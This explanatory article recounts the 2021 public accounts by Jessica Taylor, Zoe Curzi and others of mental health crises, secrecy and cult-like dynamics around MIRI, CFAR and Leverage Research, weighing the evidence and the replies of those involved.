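# The 2021 accounts of mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR

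## MIRI, CFAR, Leverage Research and the Berkeley scene before 2021

In late 2021, former members of the AI safety and rationalist scene in Berkeley, California, publicly described a series of mental health crises around two small nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how to make advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning techniques at workshops. The writers reported psychotic breaks, extreme guilt and a social life that some compared to a cult. Leaders and colleagues replied, mostly in comments on the original posts, conceding some claims and disputing others.

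MIRI and CFAR belonged to the rationalist community, which grew around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, which members call the Sequences. The community overlapped with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Many community members in Berkeley thought that AI as capable as humans might arrive within their lifetimes, and that it might end humanity if nobody learned to control it first. They called their estimates of the date "timelines", so a person with short timelines expected such AI soon. They also worried about "infohazards", information they thought would cause harm if it spread.

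Two clinical terms come up throughout the accounts. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and a psychotic break is its onset. Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of being morally bad or of causing harm.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and remained its best-known thinker. Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015. Anna Salamon headed CFAR and also did work for MIRI. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and wrote the central account of the crises, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, challenged her explanation of them. Michael Vassar had run MIRI years earlier and, by Alexander's account, later turned against it.

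### What joined MIRI and CFAR

MIRI and CFAR both descend from the Singularity Institute and had become separate by 2013. In the mid-2010s, MIRI's researchers worked mainly on mathematics. They wanted a formal theory of how an ideal agent would reason, decide and improve itself, and they hoped to use it to build a safe AI. Taylor turned down a job at Google to join them. She worked on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and still counts it among her best research.

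CFAR's staff taught people techniques for noticing and changing their own habits of thought. They also practiced "debugging", a conversation in which one person helps another find and change mental habits or blocks.

CFAR was very small. In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a former employee listed from memory six people who worked there full-time in October 2015, when the employee and one other person arrived. For October 2018, when the employee left, they listed nine people, three of them part-time. Another participant thought someone could write down the whole employment history of MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a coordinating body of the EA movement, in an hour or two. This suggests that people in the scene knew a lot about each other's affairs.

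The fullest description of the ties between MIRI and CFAR comes from someone who had spent about three years at each. The two organizations had side-by-side offices for many years and shared a lunch table for part of that time. CFAR ran programs on MIRI's behalf, including a summer fellowship. Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop, and most had had at least one debugging session with someone from CFAR, which offered these sessions as a service for a while. Each organization helped the other when it needed help.

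But this employee gave the list to warn against reading too much into it. The employee said it was "not even close to true" that the two had a common culture, that their typical staff members met often, or that people could judge life at one from life at the other. The employee also said that a CFAR staff retreat was extremely unlike a MIRI research retreat, and that the two organizations had very different ideas of what to keep confidential. A MIRI researcher mostly agreed, especially about the difference in structure, but thought that the lunch table alone nearly amounted to frequent contact. The researcher added that MIRI people had tried circling at a research retreat more than once. Circling, which CFAR's staff did often, is a group practice of speaking openly about what each person feels and notices in the moment. The former employee replied that circling made up perhaps 3 to 15 percent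 of the character of a CFAR retreat, so its use at MIRI was weak evidence that the two were alike.

Recruitment is the strongest evidence of a close link between CFAR and MIRI. One participant in the discussion guessed that CFAR had become about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. According to a former staff member, recruiting was a minor part of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018, although its staff looked for people at ordinary workshops who might suit MIRI. Recruiting became a larger part after that, through a series of workshops for computer scientists about the risks of AI. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run the workshops, which became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. The workshops stopped when the pandemic came and MIRI ended the research programs it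 had been hiring for.

These statements are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests. One organization can find recruits for another even if their staff live and work quite differently. The dates matter too, because the crises Taylor describes cluster around 2017, before the recruiting peaked. But the exchange does rule out treating "MIRI/CFAR" as one employer with one set of rules, so a practice at CFAR is not automatically evidence about MIRI.

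The community around MIRI and CFAR had no formal membership list. Taylor spent most of her social life in it, and one of her most important friendships of the period was with a housemate with whom she had bonded over psychological self-improvement. Her work, home life and friendships overlapped, which she saw as having both advantages and drawbacks. People came to CFAR events by invitation, and many important conversations included people who worked for neither organization. Taylor concedes that this makes it hard to say what either organization was responsible for, and she contrasts it with Leverage Research, where everyone knew who belonged.

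### Zoe Curzi's essay on Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a separate Bay Area group that Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland, and combined psychological experiments with plans to improve the world. Anders had devised Connection Theory, which held that people act to reach their basic goals. According to Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, the theory implied that anyone who worked out the logic behind a person's troublesome beliefs could change that person's behavior. Leverage's staff developed "charting", a way of mapping a person's beliefs and goals, and used it on each other.

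Leverage was at first on good terms with its neighbors. It ran early EA gatherings in 2013 and 2014, and CFAR's class on "goal factoring", breaking an activity down into the aims it serves, drew partly on Leverage's ideas. A commenter in the thread on Curzi's essay says relations began to cool with a 2014 panel with Anders and Salamon, where some of Anders's non-materialist views came up. Over the following years EA organizations mostly stopped working with Leverage, and its members felt shunned. The original group, now known as Leverage 1.0, broke up in 2019, and Anders kept the name for a smaller project on the history and methods of early-stage science.

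By 2021 Anders was looking for new funding. In response, a pseudonymous writer published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post collecting facts that people close to the group already knew but nobody had gathered in public. Then, on October 13, 2021, former Leverage member Zoe Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium under her own name.

Curzi's essay began with a list of her symptoms, which were trauma reactions like those people report after leaving cults. Taylor, who quotes and paraphrases the essay at length, recognized most of them from her own life in 2017. Curzi wrote that Leverage had been very good at convincing her that she was wrong and that her feelings did not matter, and that it took her years after leaving to trust herself again. She described shifting standards, a fear of ostracism, absurdly overbooked calendars and growing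 distant from old friends and family. The experience had confused her, and former members usually discussed it only in secret.

The group had a plan to save the world, and its members considered Anders and Leverage itself extremely special. Within a few months of Curzi's arrival, the supervisor who had recruited her told her in private that Anders was probably "the best philosopher who’s ever lived, better than Kant", and that his existence was a historical event. Curzi calls such beliefs "rarity narratives", meaning the conviction that one's group, or its leader, is almost alone in being able to do something vital. She wrote that the plan also depended on a team of "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks".

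The transformation was supposed to come through psychological work, and Curzi's complaint is mainly about who did that work on whom. Trainers led people through deep and vulnerable sessions while also living with them, deciding on their funding or relying on them for friendship. Sometimes two people debugged each other as equals, but she wrote that members mostly debugged people who ranked below them, and never anyone above. The people at the top debugged each other. A member could therefore reveal her private fears to the person who controlled her salary without learning that person's fears in return. Curzi did not condemn the techniques, most of which she thought a person could learn elsewhere.

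According to the essay, members came to fear in the group's last years that one person could plant harmful mental processes in another. They usually called these "objects", though some spoke of demons. A commenter in the thread who had never belonged to Leverage described how the idea reached her shared house through a friend who was dating a former member. The friend made her promise secrecy, even if others would be harmed by not knowing, and then told her that she "contained an object". The friend later said that the commenter had attacked them while she was eating breakfast. The friend also complained that they had caught an object from her and couldn't visit their partner until somebody had an hour free for "bodywork", a practice of light touch and directed attention that the commenter thought was closer to Reiki than to massage. The two housemates kept adding rules to stay apart until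 they could no longer be in the same room, and a month later both moved out.

Curzi also reported an unofficial nondisclosure agreement. People signed it as they left and so undertook not to talk badly of the organization.

A person who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed much of her essay, including the Elon Musk ambition, the belief that human nature could be changed almost at will, and working weeks of about 80 hours. That visitor saw no nondisclosure agreement and heard nothing of demons, which is consistent with both having appeared later. A participant in the Pareto Fellowship, a training program Leverage was involved in, recalled milder versions of the same things. Some fellows feared that instructors would use what they said in debugging sessions to manipulate them. The same participant had benefited from the program in many ways and found the instructors altruistic.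 A former employee also gave contrary evidence on insularity, having had partners and a counselor outside Leverage and talked freely to them about its research.

Anders's own part is harder to establish. One commenter pointed out that the essay shows little of what he personally said or ordered. For instance, the remark about Kant came from a supervisor, who may have been using Anders's name for effect. Another participant preferred to look at the whole community of helpers and admirers.

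Laurenson's history came out years later, and she says that professional fact-checkers reviewed it. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she discloses that she is friends with many former members. The journalist David Z. Morris attacked the history as "paid propaganda" in *Crying Through the Walls*, because Laurenson had taken a grant from a fund whose backers included Jaan Tallinn, a funder of Leverage. But Morris thinks that she confirms Curzi's central charge. In passages he quotes, one recruit hears screams and hysterical crying through the walls and learns that these are standard results of the psychology program. Another notices that "emergency" has become a common word for colleagues who need hours or days of help. Laurenson's sympathy for the group makes these reports more persuasive.

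### How Leverage responded

Leverage did not deny that people had been hurt. Anders published a letter offering to reimburse therapy costs for any employee of the organizations in the collaboration and promising to explain the research behind the talk of objects. He named four people, including Salamon, whom former members could approach if they distrusted him. He also announced that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community to prevent further conflict. The commenter who told the story of the shared house was critical of Leverage's conduct but found the letter "pretty heartening".

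The exit agreement caused more argument. A board member of Paradigm, Leverage's sister organization for training and coaching, sent out the text and clarified in new notes that people were free to share their own experiences. The document stated that it was not a legal agreement. One reader objected in the thread that this might not be enough, because a conscientious signatory could still feel bound by a promise, and whoever wrote it could not simply reinterpret it years later. The reader suggested declaring the whole agreement void. Another participant thought it was useful because the factions had parted on bad terms and knew a great deal about each other. Without some agreement, this participant argued, one side might publish private information and the other might retaliate.

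Leverage also ran an inquiry into what had gone wrong between 2011 and 2019. It found that three to five of roughly 45 people, or 7 to 11 percent, had extremely negative experiences. This is probably a minimum, because some of the people with the worst memories refused to talk to the investigators. The commenter who summarized the findings thought the report gave too little weight to their refusal. A separate working paper traced the "objects" to research on nonverbal communication that began in 2017, when members tried to reproduce the effects of energy healers. The paper acknowledged psychological and psychosomatic harm and a sharp rise in social tension before the breakup.

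Others on Leverage's side were less conciliatory. An employee who joined after 2019 complained that the old group had suffered years of bullying and public ridicule from people with no interest in the truth. In December 2021 Leverage's former head of operations published a long defense of the project, in which she too described ill will from rationalists and effective altruists.

Critics were afraid of Leverage. The visitor from 2014 had written about the group anonymously in 2018. After commenting openly in October 2021, the visitor learned by email that Anders had guessed who the anonymous author was. Another commenter and some effective altruists sent Curzi $15,000 and set aside $85,000 for people who might write similar accounts, to offset the downsides of speaking up.

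### Aella's remark

Many readers took Curzi's essay as a story about an outlier. Aella, a writer well known in the community, wrote that established rationalist communities had "excellent norms that prevent stuff like what happened at Leverage". In her experience, things went wrong when an isolated splinter group combined a strong leader with new norms.

Some of the evidence already in public was hard to reconcile with that. CFAR had published a statement about a man in its circle who had abused people, and had admitted that it should have noticed sooner, though it denied knowingly tolerating harm. In the thread on Curzi's essay, one participant argued that the community tended to attract people who were easy to exploit, since they were willing to donate, work for a cause and take odd ideas seriously. Newcomers could not tell who spoke for the community and who merely acted important.

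Taylor thought Aella's remark was "definitely false" and wrote her own essay to say so. She argued that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time. She declined to say which was worse, and she objected to "cult" as the main charge because ordinary companies also damage the people who work for them. Curzi's example had made it easier for her to write. Until then she had mostly kept quiet, largely because she was afraid.

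### Timeline, 2015 to 2021

- **2015:** Taylor joins MIRI. In October CFAR has about eight full-time staff.
- **Early 2017:** At a conference on AI in Asilomar, California, attendees talk of a spreading belief in short timelines.
- **2017:** Leverage's psychology researchers begin the work on nonverbal communication that later gives rise to the fear of "objects".
- **October 2017:** Taylor has a psychotic break and enters a psychiatric hospital.
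- **2018:** An anonymous author posts a critical summary of basic facts about Leverage. CFAR begins to put more of its effort into recruiting for MIRI.
- **2019:** Leverage 1.0 breaks up. Police arrest masked protesters at a CFAR event.
- **October 13, 2021:** Curzi publishes her essay.
- **By October 17, 2021:** Taylor publishes hers, and a long dispute begins in the comments.
- **October 19, 2021:** Leverage emails former members about its inquiry and the exit agreement.
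- **October 23, 2021:** Anders and Salamon hold a public conversation about Leverage's history.
- **Mid-December 2021:** Leverage's former head of operations publishes her defense of the group.
- **December 18, 2021:** Taylor publishes a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*.

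## Jessica Taylor's breakdown in 2017 and the care she received

Taylor described her illness twice. In October 2021 she gave it a few paragraphs in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, as one case among several. Scott Alexander replied that Michael Vassar's influence explained her illness, and many readers thought she had left out something important. In December she answered with *Occupational Infohazards*, which follows the crisis almost day by day. She wrote both essays four years after the events, and she was psychotic during much of what she recounts, so the details deserve some caution. But the outline is the same in both, and one of her caregivers later confirmed part of it.

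### From Stanford to the summer of 2017

Taylor had just finished a master's degree in computer science and AI at Stanford when she chose MIRI over Google, which would have paid more. She thought MIRI's work probably mattered much more for the future of the world, and she liked the people. She had reached several of the ideas in Yudkowsky's Sequences on her own, and at MIRI she could turn conversations about them into mathematics. Some people were already worried in 2015 that MIRI was a cult, but this didn't trouble her much at the time. She thought unusual beliefs could still be reasonable, even if they implied that a few researchers might have a huge effect.

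Over the next two years she took on more and more "responsibility", as she puts it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She kept noticing ways other people were inadequate to the problem of making AI safe, and concluded that solving it was uniquely her job. She left MIRI in June 2017. In the months before the breakdown she was trying to free herself from her social conditioning, and was reading Carl Jung on the hidden parts of the personality and the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck on evil. She worried that she might be "irredeemable", though her friends insisted she wasn't.

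### Three nights without sleep

The crisis began that autumn, three to four months after she left, with a psychedelic trip in Berkeley. Taylor was trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, a plan she later called "overly ambitious". She did not sleep that night. The next day she went to a family gathering, partly to overcome a habit of dwelling on what might go wrong, and again did not sleep. She then returned to Berkeley and spent a third night awake.

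Then, according to *Occupational Infohazards*, she began to hallucinate. She saw something like a mirage in the door of her house and thought it was beckoning her. She walked around town, got lost and, with her phone almost dead, called a friend, who took her to his apartment to rest. A call with another friend eased her fears, and two friends walked her home. She lay down for hours that night and still doesn't know whether she slept. In the morning she texted her friends that she had slept. Her housemate, who had heard her walking around, told one of them otherwise, and the friend came over. Taylor said "oops, I lied", and soon after collapsed on the floor.

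Taylor's friends tried to look after her at home for about a week. One day she stepped into the sunlight and had perhaps the most ecstatic experience of her life, then decided she had botched some kind of ritual and felt ashamed. Another time she lay in bed staring at the ceiling, afraid of what she might do. A friend sitting with her noticed that she was breathing very abnormally and called for emergency help. Taylor had become catatonic, barely able to move or respond. The friend went with her in the ambulance and stayed in the hospital room. Intravenous benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, brought her out of it, and the hospital sent her home.

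One night Taylor left the house through her window to find out whether the world outside was as strange as she suspected. A friend found her and walked her back. Someone called her parents, who arrived the next day and took her to the emergency room. She was catatonic there for about two days, then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house. She was severely depressed for months afterward. In October 2021 she was still depressed, though less severely, and was recovering from symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

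### What she believed while she was ill

Taylor believed she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed significant parts of the world with demonic powers, and was living in a hell she had made. She thought she might have started World War III. She also felt that she was controlling or subtly threatening the people around her with her mind, and she saw signs that she was hurting them, though she found none of these signs convincing afterwards. While catatonic, she kept still because she thought moving would harm people nearby. She seriously considered suicide, but decided against it when she concluded that her death would harm others more than her life would.

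In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor calls this state "intensely scrupulous", which fits. In her delusions she had enormous power, as is typical of delusions of grandeur, but she felt guilty about it and tried to stop using it. She also says her state was in line with the scrupulosity people report after leaving cults. This comparison is a theory about where the guilt came from, and someone could accept that the delusions were scrupulous but still doubt that MIRI, or any group, had produced them.

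Unlike her belief about World War III, one of her apparently paranoid beliefs had some basis. During the week at home she felt that people were "containing" her and covering something up. Years later, one of the people who had looked after her told her that they had in fact been containing her and hiding how ill she was.

### Taylor's list of causes

To explain her illness, Taylor later argued in *Occupational Infohazards* that MIRI had pressed her into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely, by default, to do immense damage. Her job included thinking about AI strategy, which people at MIRI took to include the possibility of an AI torturing vast numbers of people. Her friends and her reading drew her attention further towards evil and hell, and she found a chapter depicting hell in Alexander's novel *Unsong* particularly disturbing. MIRI's secrecy rules kept her from discussing most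 of this. She considers the main problem to be the combination of frightening ideas and enforced silence, rather than the ideas alone.

She adds that she had come to see people around her as working against each other and against MIRI's mission. She thinks this suspicion was substantially justified and that the circumstances that justified it also made trauma more likely.

Taylor's list of people who played some part in her psychosis includes Yudkowsky, Soares, Salamon, Vassar and Alexander, as well as Martin Heidegger, Lao Tse and Jesus Christ. Her "highly-uncertain guess" is that Soares and Yudkowsky each contributed more than Vassar did, but she thinks it makes limited sense to divide the causes among individuals. She says she is tracing causes and not assigning blame.

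A list that includes Heidegger and Jesus mostly explains what the delusions were about. Someone who spends two years thinking about how an AI might create hell will probably think about hell if she becomes psychotic, just as a devout Christian might think about the devil, but that doesn't mean those thoughts made her psychotic. A MIRI employee who had not overlapped with Taylor made a similar objection in the comments, saying that the secrecy rules may have entered her psychosis simply because they were part of her surroundings. The employee granted that a "professionally-paranoid" workplace will not help someone already becoming ill.

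Taylor also sometimes presented inferences as observations. She first wrote that part of her job was to imagine herself as the person about to build the worst possible AI. When a commenter doubted that anyone at MIRI had suggested this, Taylor replied that nobody specifically had, but that the general research landscape had implied it. She later reworded the passage. Her reply weakens the claim about MIRI, but not her report that she did imagine such things and found them extremely stressful.

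### Drugs, sleep, medication and disposition

Taylor's own account also supports other explanations. The psychedelic trip came immediately before the first of three sleepless nights, and the hallucinations began after the third. She calls sleep deprivation a common cause of psychosis and says it was relevant in her case. But sleeplessness can also be an early sign of a psychotic episode, so it is hard to know whether the three nights brought on the break or were already part of it.

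Two medications may have made Taylor's condition worse. Vassar, who spoke to her for less than an hour that week, suggested one to help her sleep, and it intensified the psychosis. She thinks he might have predicted this if he had thought more carefully, but she considers his suggestion a reasonable guess because the drug also reduces anxiety. Another new medication may have contributed to her catatonia. Neither drug could have started the crisis, because she was already hallucinating, but they may be part of the reason a week of rest at home failed.

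She may also have been more vulnerable than most people. In *Occupational Infohazards* she describes herself as mildly schizotypal, meaning she has some traits related to schizophrenia but not the illness itself. This is weak evidence, because it rests on an online self-diagnosis that she reported after the psychosis, so the traits may be an effect of the illness rather than something that preceded it. The idea that some people are more vulnerable is common, however. When CFAR announced new workshops in 2025, it advised anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first. CFAR cited some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and its own workshops can trigger episodes in people with such tendencies. It also asked participants not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

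Her work may still have contributed. The symptoms she shared with Curzi appeared before she became psychotic, so something was already wrong before that final week. Long stress may have made her more vulnerable, and it may have been one reason she wanted to repair her mind with psychedelics. But most people around MIRI and CFAR never had a psychotic break, as she acknowledges, so the work alone cannot have been enough to cause hers. Most likely, MIRI was the source of much of what she believed when she was ill and may have raised her risk, while the drug and the lost sleep better explain the timing of her breakdown.

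### Was MIRI worse than Google?

Alexander had written that Vassar considers ordinary society corrupt and traumatizing. Taylor and Vassar do believe that professionals regularly go through trauma in corrupt workplaces. Taylor therefore argued that either her problems at MIRI and CFAR were not unusually severe for a professional, or the two organizations were significantly worse than companies like Google for their employees' mental well-being. By this argument, a reader who finds her story shocking would have to think badly either of MIRI and CFAR or of professional life in general.

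The commenter who had questioned her account of her job called this "a heck of a missing middle", because her problems could have come from outside work. Taylor answered that she had still experienced them at MIRI, whatever else had caused them. She also changed the wording, and the published version no longer calls the second possibility "the only possible alternative hypothesis". In that version, Taylor still judges her employer by the severity of her problems, which is the inference the commenter objected to.

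The argument is stronger if "problems" means working conditions, such as secrecy or pressure from managers. Those conditions either were or were not unusually bad, and her employer was responsible for them. But then the psychotic break is not one of the problems, since it happened months after she left, and she needs separate evidence to connect it to her job. The MIRI employee also objected that the either-or treats MIRI and CFAR as one workplace and ignores the possibility that a job was good on some days and bad on others, or hurt one person and not another.

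Her evidence about Google is also thin. Taylor had talked at length with a woman who rose high in its management. The woman said she was traumatized, and her physical problems seemed worse than Taylor's. A commenter who had held a senior non-management job there said that it "certainly traumatized" him, though less badly than Curzi and Taylor seemed to have been hurt, judging by their accounts. Taylor also cites *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. These sources suggest that large companies can damage people, but they don't allow a comparison of rates of harm. Taylor accepts that her sample may be biased, and says that if it is, MIRI was substantially worse than Google.

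Taylor wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she was "not sad" to have gone to MIRI instead of Google or academia, and had no reason to think that either would have been better for her intellectual well-being or her career. In December she added that the job had let her study interesting philosophical questions with very smart people, for much more money than a university would have paid. She does not regret trying psychedelics either. She believes that she grew from the whole experience, largely by being painfully aware of what was bad about it. These views are compatible with what she says about harm, because someone can be glad of a job and still think it helped to make her ill.

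### A week of care at home

Taylor's friends fetched her when she was lost, came to the house, sat with her, called for help when her breathing changed and searched for her at night. Taylor lists several problems with the care she received. Her friends applied some degree of coercion until they thought she was well, which required sleeping, so she became anxious about sleep and slept less. She spent much of the day in bed when a walk might have helped. She also felt that nobody wanted to find out what was going on in her mind.

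One friend tested whether she could still reason by asking her to prove a formula about complex numbers. She gave a geometric argument with a diagram. He said she might have remembered it and asked for an algebraic proof, which she couldn't produce and thinks she couldn't have produced when healthy. She believes that he and others then concluded that she could no longer do mathematics. This made her more afraid that people would use her poor reasoning to justify forcing her to do things. Days later she tried a much easier beginner's programming exercise and was horrified that she couldn't get it to work. Her friends were therefore right that something was badly wrong, though the request for a proof was a poor test of it.

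Taylor's judgment of her friends softened between the two essays. In October she wrote that their "treatment" had mostly made the problem worse. In December she wrote that the situation had been incredibly confusing for everyone and that they had done better than most Berkeley rationalists would have. By then she was defending some of the same friends against Alexander, which may have affected her tone. She also called their decision to send her to a psychiatric institution reasonable in retrospect. In her day-by-day account, her parents took her to the emergency room, and nobody asked whether she wanted to go into a psychiatric hospital. Both versions can be true if the friends made the decision and then called her parents. Taylor believed that Vassar was in the group chat where they decided, but she wasn't sure.

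The first hospital relieved Taylor's catatonia but discharged her while she was still psychotic. At the psychiatric hospital, she had almost no real communication with anyone about her thoughts, had to take improv classes, and was afraid of sexual assault. She learned to comply because she thought it was the only way to get out reasonably soon. But she also credits such institutions with making suicide difficult, and considers herself lucky that they did.

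In October she had proposed an alternative, a group that takes strange experiences seriously, helps with practical needs and checks ideas against reality. She inferred that Leverage had managed this better than the circle around MIRI and CFAR, unless its members' psychoses had also led to hospital or jail. Her own case gives this only limited support, because she had been discussing unusual ideas with the friends at her house for months and her condition still got worse. She would probably answer that they stopped listening once she was ill.

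### Why people avoid helping

A commenter on *Occupational Infohazards* argued that few people take on this kind of work because someone who sees a friend heading for a breakdown has an incentive to get out of "the radius of blame". Hardly anyone hears about it if the friend recovers, but everyone does if things go badly, and the helper's mistake then sounds easier to avoid than it was. In the commenter's view, anyone who helps repeatedly will eventually be associated with a disaster. The commenter had seen Vassar help in a fair number of crises that ended without disaster, and so read the bad stories about him differently.

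This is a good reason not to judge a helper by the known failures alone. It can't show that a particular helper was effective, because that would require a count of the successes, and the only evidence of those here is one person's recollection. The commenter also thought that friends have real advantages over institutions, since they know the person and can offer a familiar place instead of something like a prison.

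Taylor describes a related reluctance in 2020, when a friend of hers asked two other people on the phone whether they would investigate if the friend disappeared. Over several hours, neither would answer yes or no. One later explained that they had been afraid of making a commitment they would not keep.

In a 2025 statement, apparently by Salamon, the author recalls trying to track serious mental health problems among rationalists in CFAR's early years, roughly 2012 to 2017, and organizing people to care for those in acute need. She says she spent more than 200 hours on psychosis. She did this work partly because she cared and partly because she expected others to credit or blame her for what happened. She says she mostly stopped around 2018 because Vassar seemed to have declared "memetic war" on her, some effective altruists were criticizing her and CFAR over the abusive man in CFAR's circle,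 the community had grown too large to follow, and she had less energy to spare. She still felt responsible for people at CFAR's events and helped when she heard of a crisis, but she no longer looked for crises herself.

Two hundred hours is a lot of time for a volunteer to give, but very little for a community of several thousand people. In another comment, the same author says she spent those hours over 15 years, or about 13 hours a year, trying to understand the problem. She doubts that anyone in the community now sees looking after its health as their main duty. She contrasts this with a church parish, where some people have that role and others cook meals for a bereaved family when asked.

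She advises someone with mild signs of mania or psychosis to sleep if at all possible, avoid alcohol, coffee and other drugs, put off major decisions, and perhaps see a psychiatrist. She recommends gardening or washing the dishes over mathematics, philosophy or politics. In 2017 Taylor's friends gave her a mathematics test, and Vassar gave her philosophical advice, which she found useful.

By this account, Salamon was still keeping watch when Taylor fell ill, but Taylor does not name her among the people who helped. The best example Taylor could recall of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health was a referral to Salamon for advice on coping with keeping secrets. Taylor never took it up because she did not trust Salamon and thought she would put political loyalties first.

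## Secrecy and extreme stakes at MIRI

The secrets Taylor had to keep resulted from a change of direction at MIRI. In 2017 the organization revised its view of the strategic situation and, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, began exploring new lines of research while continuing its older mathematical work. Its leaders also came to expect human-level AI sooner and started keeping more of their research private. Taylor left that June, so she saw only the first months of this. Soares, who had been her boss, and a former colleague who posts on LessWrong as "orthonormal" both answered her in detail. They confirmed much of what she described, but often remembered it as milder or as having a different purpose.

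### Shorter timelines and a plan for the world

At the Asilomar conference in early 2017, another attendee told Taylor that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR also shortened their estimates, and Taylor writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that they thought such AI would probably come in less than 20 years. One person noticed that his estimates kept getting shorter and decided to make the whole change at once, which is sensible if you can already predict how your opinion will change.

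Taylor expected it later. She says people tried hard to convince her that she was wrong about the date, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone in the community told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of knowing how far to trust one's own reasoning. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would reject this way of arguing.

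Orthonormal agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved sharply toward short timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others. But orthonormal saw nothing sinister in this, because the leaders really believed it and a team that may have little time does better if everyone takes that possibility seriously. Orthonormal had never been fully persuaded either, and would not have been surprised whether or not human-level AI arrived soon. So it was possible to work at MIRI without sharing the leaders' confidence. AI progress since 2017 has also made a forecast of under 20 years look much less strange than it did to Taylor then.

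The short deadline made MIRI's plans more urgent. Taylor wrote that Soares often spoke of needing a plan to make the whole future go well. In her example, a narrow-task "genie" AI would design nanotechnology, people would use that nanotechnology to create a digital copy of a human mind, and a small group could then take over the world. Soares replied that this was his best concrete idea at the time and that he was not very confident in it. He also thought she had misunderstood "we", which he used to mean humanity, not MIRI. Taylor then added a note to her essay saying that the plan was only an example and that the small group did not have to be MIRI.

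Orthonormal confirmed that MIRI's staff thought their organization had a rare role, and argued that anyone who knew of an equally capable group should have joined it. The staff sometimes joked about how far humanity's chances would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher. They usually agreed that Yudkowsky would be the worst single loss, but that a couple of the others together mattered more. Orthonormal called the joke ridiculous and somewhat mean. The joke also shows how personal the stakes had become, with staff ranking colleagues by how much the world needed them.

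In a long reply to *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares wrote that he thinks people alive today, especially those working on AI, have an extreme ability to affect the future. But he thinks researchers at the top AI companies have more of it than MIRI's do, and he doesn't expect MIRI's researchers to cause astronomical harm by default. He was sorry that Taylor had felt coerced into a view he did not recognize as his. She answered that she was not accusing him of coercing her on purpose, and that she had probably given in to MIRI's outlook less than other researchers had, because she criticized it more.

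They also disagreed about what MIRI thought of its competitors. Taylor had suggested persuading researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to care about safety. She says Yudkowsky and Soares called this naive because DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even for good reasons. She also says they thought it reasonable for MIRI to compete by building precursors to human-level AI itself. Yudkowsky did not remember this and thought it didn't sound like him. After Taylor described the setting, a living room at a research retreat, he said such a conversation could have happened. He added that a nuanced discussion with outsiders present was very different from what her essay implied, and she replied that the other people she had named worked for MIRI at the time. Soares said he had always favored talking to the laboratories' leaders, but he expected persuasion to take too long and thought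 they would be more likely to listen to someone who had already solved the problem.

### Asking colleagues about their work

Taylor's most specific complaint is that MIRI told its researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were instead supposed to describe their work to an executive, whom she later identified as Soares, and he would connect people with similar projects. She learned almost nothing about the secret projects.

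Orthonormal remembered some secrecy, but did not remember being forbidden to know at least roughly what a colleague was working on. The leaders had told the team that some things might have to stay secret, and had applied "some basic levels" of secrecy to ideas that might help people build powerful AI, not only make it safe. Orthonormal thought this had less to do with timelines than with the race between DeepMind and its new rival OpenAI, since companies would use any advance immediately. Orthonormal had sometimes been deliberately vague about whether they knew anything secret, and hoped this had not added to Taylor's impression.

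Soares said orthonormal's account more or less matched his own memory. In December he explained how he thought the rule had come about. Some researchers wanted to do closed research, and the staff then argued at length about whether a project's leader could keep private the results, the general direction, or perhaps even the names of the people involved. He wanted them to stop debating these questions and get back to work, so he said something like "come to me if you're having trouble". As he remembers it, only the defaults had changed, and anyone could still publish their own research with his full support.

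Taylor held to her version. She specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and objecting to it. She thought MIRI might have changed it after she complained. But she and Soares agree that researchers could hide whether they had a secret project, and that Soares acted as a go-between. A researcher entitled to conceal a project can easily take a colleague's question about it as an intrusion, so permission to stay silent may have worked as a ban on asking, whatever Soares intended.

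A friend of Taylor's compared the rule to a standard cult tactic of keeping victims from talking to each other. One commenter replied that cults do this to stop members from discussing how the group treats them, whereas MIRI's rule covered only research. Taylor answered that part of the research was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and that discussing it was one way to discuss whether the secrecy policy was wise. This argument is weak, because two researchers could discuss the policy without describing their projects. The comparison with Leverage's exit agreement is also weak, because MIRI never pressed Taylor to sign anything like it, although she says MIRI had pressed members to sign a nondisclosure agreement years earlier, during a legal dispute.

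### A forecast and the mathematics of threats

Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when human-level AI would arrive. She says she was discouraged on the grounds that serious discussion of the date among rationalists would make such AI arrive sooner and be more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous that work is. She doesn't say who discouraged her. Soares answered only the passages that cited him personally and did not discuss this one.

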